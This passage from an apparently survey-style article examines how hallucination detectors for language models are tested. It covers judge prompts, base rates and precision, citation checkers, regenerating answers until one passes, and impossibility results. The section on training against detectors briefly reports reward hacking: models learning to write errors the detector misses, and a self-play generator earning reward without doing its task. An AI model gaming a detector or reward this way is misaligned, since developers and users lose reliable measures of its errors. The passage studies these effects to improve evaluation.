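Changing the prompt raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.78 on Llama's answers, and from 0.02 to 0.62 on Mistral's. Under the original faithfulness prompt, it had flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 sound answers. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, apparently because it already allowed true additions under that prompt. The two capable models applied the same instructions differently, so using a capable model does not guarantee that the labels follow the intended criterion.

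Two more tests support this explanation. The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one. Only the criterion made a detectable difference. They also removed the added details from a set of answers, which cut the false-alarm rate under the faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%.

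Even with a clear criterion, Llama 3 8B, the weakest judge, missed about two thirds of the hallucinated answers in the real data. It could apply the criterion, since it had passed a check on simple made-up cases.

ROUGE-L mostly missed errors in this study, whereas Janiak and colleagues found that it mostly raised false alarms. The results differ because they used the customary threshold of 0.3, while the thresholds that best matched the human labels here were between 0.03 and 0.10. At such a low threshold, an answer passes if it shares even a few words with the reference. Tuning the threshold replaced false alarms with missed errors but did not produce good labels.

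Published tests of detectors vary widely in how they decide whether an answer is correct. Among the papers that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed, some count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3, and others require 0.5. Some use embedding similarity instead, with a cutoff of 0.5 in one paper and 0.9 in another. The same detector could therefore receive a different AUROC in each paper, even if it gave the same answers the same scores.

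The study is limited because all its error counts depend on one person's labels, its three answering models are small, and its questions are in English with short references. Tests of summaries or of answers from retrieved documents are usually meant to measure faithfulness, in which case the factual prompt would be the wrong one.

### What a sound test needs

*Rethinking Evaluation* lists seven properties of a good test set: natural errors, human-verified test labels, long sources, training labels with realistic mistakes, both contradicted and unsupported content, answers from several models, and several subject areas. None of the 23 earlier sets it compares has all seven. The same researchers built TRIVIA+ to have all seven, using 3,224 answers from three models.

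Long sources matter in a test set because detectors that do well on short sources can fail on long ones. On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.725 when the source was under 1,000 characters and 0.504 when it was over 5,000. A general-purpose judge's F1 fell less, from 0.712 to 0.621. The longest source in RAGTruth's question-answering part has about 2,800 characters, so testing on that part could not have revealed the problem.

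People also find it hard to check answers against long sources. After two rounds of training, the TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time when alone and 89% of the time when two agreed. The researchers therefore collected up to six votes on each sentence. Labels from a language model acting as a judge would have been cheaper, but they favor detectors that resemble the judge. A judge with three sample answers in its prompt had an F1 of 0.929 against labels written by a language model and 0.692 against the human labels.

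TRIVIA+ has its own selection problem because it includes only questions on which the largest model's answer shared very few words with the reference, a filter meant to find hallucinations more quickly. It therefore probably contains few errors such as "23 episodes" for "24 episodes". TRIVIA+ reports that detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap, but the comparison covers only this narrow range.

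A developer can avoid several of these problems by building a test from their own system's answers. The developer first writes down the criterion, including how to label true additions and blank fields, then has two people label a sample independently. If they often disagree, the instructions need revising before anyone labels the rest. A judge can then label further answers if its verdicts match the human labels on that sample under the same criterion.

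Besides answer length, the baselines should include word overlap with the source and the type of task. If one of them does nearly as well as the detector, the labels in the test set can probably be predicted without judging whether the source supports the answer. Putting all answers about the same document in either the training data or the test data prevents a classifier from scoring well by learning which documents produce errors. A second test set, not used for training or for choosing the threshold, shows whether the detector depends on peculiarities of the first.

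A test set needs many hallucinated answers to measure a detector's miss rate precisely, however many sound answers it contains. If a detector misses 2 of 20 hallucinated answers, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 3% to 30%. With 10 misses in 100, it runs from about 6% to 17%. Even with 100 hallucinated answers, researchers can't rank two detectors whose miss rates differ by five points, unless they test both on the same answers and the detectors mostly miss the same ones.

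## What a flag or a pass tells the user

A detector's miss rate is the share of hallucinated answers it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other answers it flags. A user who sees only the verdict needs to know how likely an answer is to be hallucinated, given that the detector passed or flagged it. That probability depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are hallucinated.

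### From error rates to probabilities

Let b be the base rate, M the miss rate and F the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(hallucinated | flag) = b(1 − M) / (b(1 − M) + (1 − b)F)

P(hallucinated | pass) = bM / (bM + (1 − b)(1 − F))

The first formula gives the detector's precision at base rate b. The table applies both formulas to 10,000 answers, using the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for *pplx* and *gpt-6-sol* on RAGTruth, where the two detectors tied on balanced accuracy. It compares a case where 2% of the answers are hallucinated with one where 35.3% are, as in the RAGTruth test set.

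| | *pplx*, 2% | *gpt-6-sol*, 2% | *pplx*, 35.3% | *gpt-6-sol*, 35.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers caught | 137 | 188 | 2,415 | 3,317 |
| Misses | 63 | 12 | 1,110 | 208 |
| False alarms | 314 | 2,822 | 207 | 1,865 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 6% | 92% | 64% |
| Share of passed answers that are hallucinated | 0.7% | 0.2% | 15% | 4% |

At the 2% base rate, a reviewer would read about 16 answers flagged by *gpt-6-sol* to find one hallucination, compared with about three flagged by *pplx*. *gpt-6-sol* misses 51 fewer hallucinations but raises 2,509 more false alarms, so under the cost rule it is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 49 times as much as a false alarm. At the 35.3% base rate, the break-even ratio is 1.84, as calculated earlier.

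The share of passed answers that are sound also needs a baseline. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, 98% are sound before any check, and among those *pplx* passes, the share is 99.3%. A vendor whose detector never flags anything could truthfully advertise that 98% of passed answers are sound.

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to odds than to probabilities. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is hallucinated by (1 − M)/F, which is about 21 for *pplx* and 3.3 for *gpt-6-sol*. A pass multiplies them by M/(1 − F), which is 0.33 for *pplx* and 0.08 for *gpt-6-sol*. A flag from *pplx* is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is hallucinated than a flag from *gpt-6-sol*, but a pass from *pplx* is weaker evidence that it isn't.

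When hallucinations are rare, precision is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If *pplx* had a false-alarm rate of 6.4% instead of 3.2%, only 18% of its flags would be correct at the 2% base rate. A developer therefore needs many sound answers in the test set to estimate precision.

### Citation checkers at a low base rate

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) does this calculation for models that check whether the references in a scientific paper are real and accurate. Conferences now screen for invented references. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, found fabricated citations in 53. The table shows four of the models, tested without access to a database. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

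| Model | Hallucinated references caught | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that would be right at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

On the benchmark, where more than half of the references are hallucinated, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 of the four and misses more than half of the hallucinated references. At a realistic base rate, however, its flags would be the most reliable. Since each flag is an accusation against a named author, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend treating it as a reason for a person to check the reference, not as a finding.

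When GPT-5.1 could run up to five database searches per reference, it caught 96.7% of the hallucinated references, but its false-alarm rate rose to 47.8%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from some databases.

A rule-based checker that passed only its undecided cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better. It caught 99.0% with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, so about 35% of its flags would be right at the 2% base rate. However, its developers designed it alongside the benchmark and treat this result as an upper limit.

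### Why averages mislead on hard questions

The base rate also varies between questions. Suppose a detector misses 30% of hallucinated answers and flags 5% of sound ones, whatever the question.

| Share of the model's answers that are wrong on this kind of question | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 90% | 74% |

If nine in ten users ask the easiest kind of question and the tenth asks the hardest kind, 6.5% of all passed answers are wrong. This average greatly understates the risk for users who ask the hardest kind, whose passed answers are wrong about three times in four, and overstates it for everyone else.

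Real detectors' error rates also change with difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a model that checked software patches was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. A developer should therefore measure the base rate and the detector's error rates separately for each kind of question.

### Regenerating until an answer passes

Some systems respond to a flag by having the model write another answer, and repeat this until one passes. Iyengar derives how often this produces a right answer. Let p be the chance that each new answer is right, t the chance that the detector passes a right answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. The chance that any one answer passes is s = tp + f(1 − p). If the attempts at a question are independent, the chance of ending with a right answer within N attempts is

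(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As the number of attempts N grows, the second factor approaches 1, but the first, the share of passed answers that are right, stays the same. The table applies the formula to the hardest questions above, with p = 0.1, t = 0.95 and f = 0.3.

| Attempts allowed | User sees a right answer | User sees a wrong answer | User sees no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 27% | 63.5% |
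| 5 | 23% | 66% | 10% |
| 20 | 26% | 74% | Less than 0.1% |

With a single attempt, the detector withholds most wrong answers. With 20 attempts, nearly every user sees an answer, and about three quarters of those answers are wrong. Regeneration works much better on the easiest questions, where five attempts raise the chance of a right answer from 85.5% to 96.6% and the chance of a wrong one only from 3% to 3.4%.

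In the mix of nine easy questions to one hard question, allowing unlimited attempts raises the share of displayed answers that are wrong from 6.5% to 10.4%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programs checked by automated tests. Programs for the easy tasks passed within a few attempts, and the hard tasks that remained were more likely to produce faulty programs that passed.

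The number of attempts is therefore useful information. In the same mix, an answer that passes on the first attempt has a 6.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 45% for one that passes on the third attempt after two flags. A system could stop after two or three attempts and tell the user that it has no reliable answer.

Extra judges did not always help in Iyengar's tests. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the share of problems answered correctly by at most 0.3 percentage points. On difficult science questions, the same change raised that share by as much as 4.8 points.

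### Training a model against its detector

A developer can also use a detector's score as a reward when training the answering model. The model may then learn to produce errors that the detector misses, so the flag rate falls faster than the hallucination rate. Measuring the result requires a different detector, and preferably human reviewers too.

*KuaFu* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long records of user behavior, using a reward model that penalized fabrication, omission and other errors. On 1,000 questions scored by a separate, stronger judge, fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% and fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. Human reviewers found a similar trend. Missed or incomplete answers became slightly more common, so the trained model was a little more cautious.

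Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, report that training cut a small model's hallucination rate from 85.5% to 37.7%. This is weaker evidence because they measured the rate with their own detector, so it would also fall if the model had learned to write errors that the detector passes.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations to imitate the verdicts of a larger model with web search, then used the probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for retracting or correcting doubtful claims. During Gemma's training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't earn a higher reward just by changing its own activations.

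The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself making fewer errors. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which improved the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections fixing the original errors. This result also required generating 32 versions of each correction and keeping the one with the best probe score. Most of the benefit would therefore disappear if a developer deployed the trained model without the probes.

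*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rewarded a generator for writing hallucinations that a detector finds difficult, to use as training data for the detector. The paper calls this objective "highly vulnerable to reward hacking", meaning that the generator can earn the reward without doing the intended task. The hacking put wrong labels into the training data, so the researchers added conditions to the reward.

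### New models and new subjects

The probabilities above are valid only while the detector's error rates stay the same, and a new answering model can change those rates. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this. Teams trained detectors on Arabic questions and answers, and the organizers ran the detectors on two hidden test sets of new questions. Models that appeared in the training data answered the first set, and two models that did not appear there answered the second. The detectors could not search for evidence.

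| Detector | AUROC, familiar models | AUROC, unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| REGLAT | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| ARBERT (organizers' baseline) | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| NAMAA | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| Sense | 0.746 | 0.720 |

Nine of the eleven detectors did worse on the unseen models, mostly by less than five points. New questions seem to have been the bigger problem. For familiar models, REGLAT's AUROC fell from 0.941 on the development data to 0.772 on the test data. Alansari and colleagues point out that the test contained only questions chosen because they provoke hallucinations, whereas the development data was a mixture, so part of this fall reflects harder questions.

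A fixed threshold can fail even when the scores still rank answers fairly well. On the unseen models, Sense's AUROC was still 0.720, but its macro-F1 fell from 71.5% in development to 48.3%. The drop in macro-F1 matters more to users because they see only the verdict.

Other studies found that detectors transferred well between models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), activation probes trained on one model's answers worked on answers from other models, though every probe did worse on answers from larger models. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on mathematics answers from GPT-4o-mini, and the detector remained accurate on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B.

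A better answering model may make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems with a fixed set of tests. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of those from the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A similar comparison on mathematics used reward models, which score answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each answering model, so developers should reset it whenever they change the answering model.

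Changes of subject appear to be harder for detectors to handle, as *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found for activation classifiers. Newer material can cause similar problems. On references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate in *HALLMARK* rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, because the model tended to flag papers newer than its training data. Two Claude models with more recent training data had almost the same false-alarm rates on old and new papers.

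### How people respond to flags

A correct flag helps only if the user acts on it. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents. They saw a model's answer, which often contained inserted errors, and could open the source documents. They used four displays in turn.

| Display | Quiz accuracy | Times they opened the source, per 20 tasks |
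|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% | Not stated |
| Suspect sentences in one color | 84.4% | Not stated |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% | 12.3 |
| Two colors and a written explanation | 86.9% | 9.1 |

All three kinds of highlighting improved accuracy. The differences among them could be due to chance, but participants ranked the displays with more information as more useful. There is weak evidence that participants opened the source less often when they had an explanation, perhaps because they relied on it instead.

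These flags were unusually reliable. The detector, GPT-5, caught all 104 sentences with inserted errors and wrongly flagged only 19 of the 501 others, so 85% of its flags were right. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues reversed the detector's labels on half of the tasks. People were 78.6% accurate with the reversed labels and 90.0% accurate with the normal ones. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two halves used different questions. With the reversed labels, people were about as accurate as they had been with no highlights. Nobody in this study used a detector whose flags were mostly wrong, as either judge's would be at a 2% base rate.

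Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people checking answers with many hallucinations were 56% accurate with no warning, 69% with a standard warning and 81% with a warning tailored to the answer. On answers with no hallucinations, their accuracy was 100%, 97% and 100%, so the tailored warnings did not make people reject sound answers.

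*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with a model's help. The measures tested included a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. The review concludes that warnings change awareness more easily than behavior, and that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on both good and bad advice.

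### Whether automated detection is possible in principle

All these limits concern particular detectors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any program could learn to detect hallucinations, given unlimited time and computing power. Their model has four parts:

- There is a list, possibly infinite, of possible worlds. Each world is a set of true statements, and one of them, K, is the real one.
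- The language model is the set G of all statements it can produce. It hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.
- The detector sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds.
- After each statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

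There are no prompts, the examples contain no mistakes, and the detector never learns whether a guess was right.

The first theorem is that detection is possible exactly when the detector could identify the real world from true statements alone. Dana Angluin had already described the condition for this, which is that each world has a finite set of statements that distinguishes it from every smaller world contained in it. Few collections of worlds meet this condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that it fails even for the collection of all regular languages, which are sets of strings that simple pattern rules can describe.

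An imaginary council that votes on an endless series of bills shows the difficulty. In world 1 it approves only bill 1, in world 2 only bills 1 and 2, and so on. In one more world it approves every bill. The language model claims that the council approved every bill, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where this is true.

Suppose the detector repeatedly receives "The council approved bill 1." It must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, since this may be world 1. When bill 2 appears, the same reasoning applies to world 2. If the council approves every bill, the detector guesses wrong after each new bill and never settles on the right answer. It can't distinguish a bill the council rejected from one whose record hasn't appeared yet.

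(The paper's own example of an impossible case is mistaken. Its worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, but a detector can identify the right one from the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. The theorem is unaffected.)

In the second theorem, the detector eventually sees every possible statement, each correctly labeled true or false. Detection then becomes possible for every such list of worlds. The detector guesses that the model doesn't hallucinate until a statement labeled false turns out to be in G, and from then on guesses that it does. This works because any false statement the model can make will eventually appear with its label.

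Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with expert feedback. The result broadly fits practice, since the classifiers described earlier all learn from examples of both supported and unsupported claims. But the proof doesn't show that a detector can learn from some errors to recognize others. Its method detects an error only after that exact error appears in the labeled data, and there is no limit on how long that takes. Until then, "does not hallucinate" is only a default guess, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a pass.

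A user wants to know whether a particular answer is hallucinated, but the theorems are about whether a model ever hallucinates, which current models are already known to do. The impossibility result does not rule out checking a particular answer against a source, because the detector then only has to compare two texts. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs, what happens if some labels are wrong, and whether a detector could tell if the hallucination rate exceeds a limit.

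### What a pass cannot cover

Even a detector with no misses would pass some misleading answers, because they fall outside what it checks. The transit item provides three examples.

The first is an error in the source itself. If the item contains a misprint, a faithful summary repeats it and passes. The user can find the error only by checking a second source, such as the council's minutes.

The second is an omission. A summary might report the money and Mayor Ortiz's forecast but leave out Hsu's vote. Every claim in the summary is supported, yet a reader could conclude that nobody objected. To detect this, a program has to list the main facts in the source and check whether the answer includes them.

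The third is a claim that the detector never checked. If the splitter drops "Construction will begin next spring", no classifier checks it, and the summary can pass based on its other claims alone. A developer can reduce this risk by matching each extracted claim to its sentence in the answer and marking any sentence without a match as unchecked.
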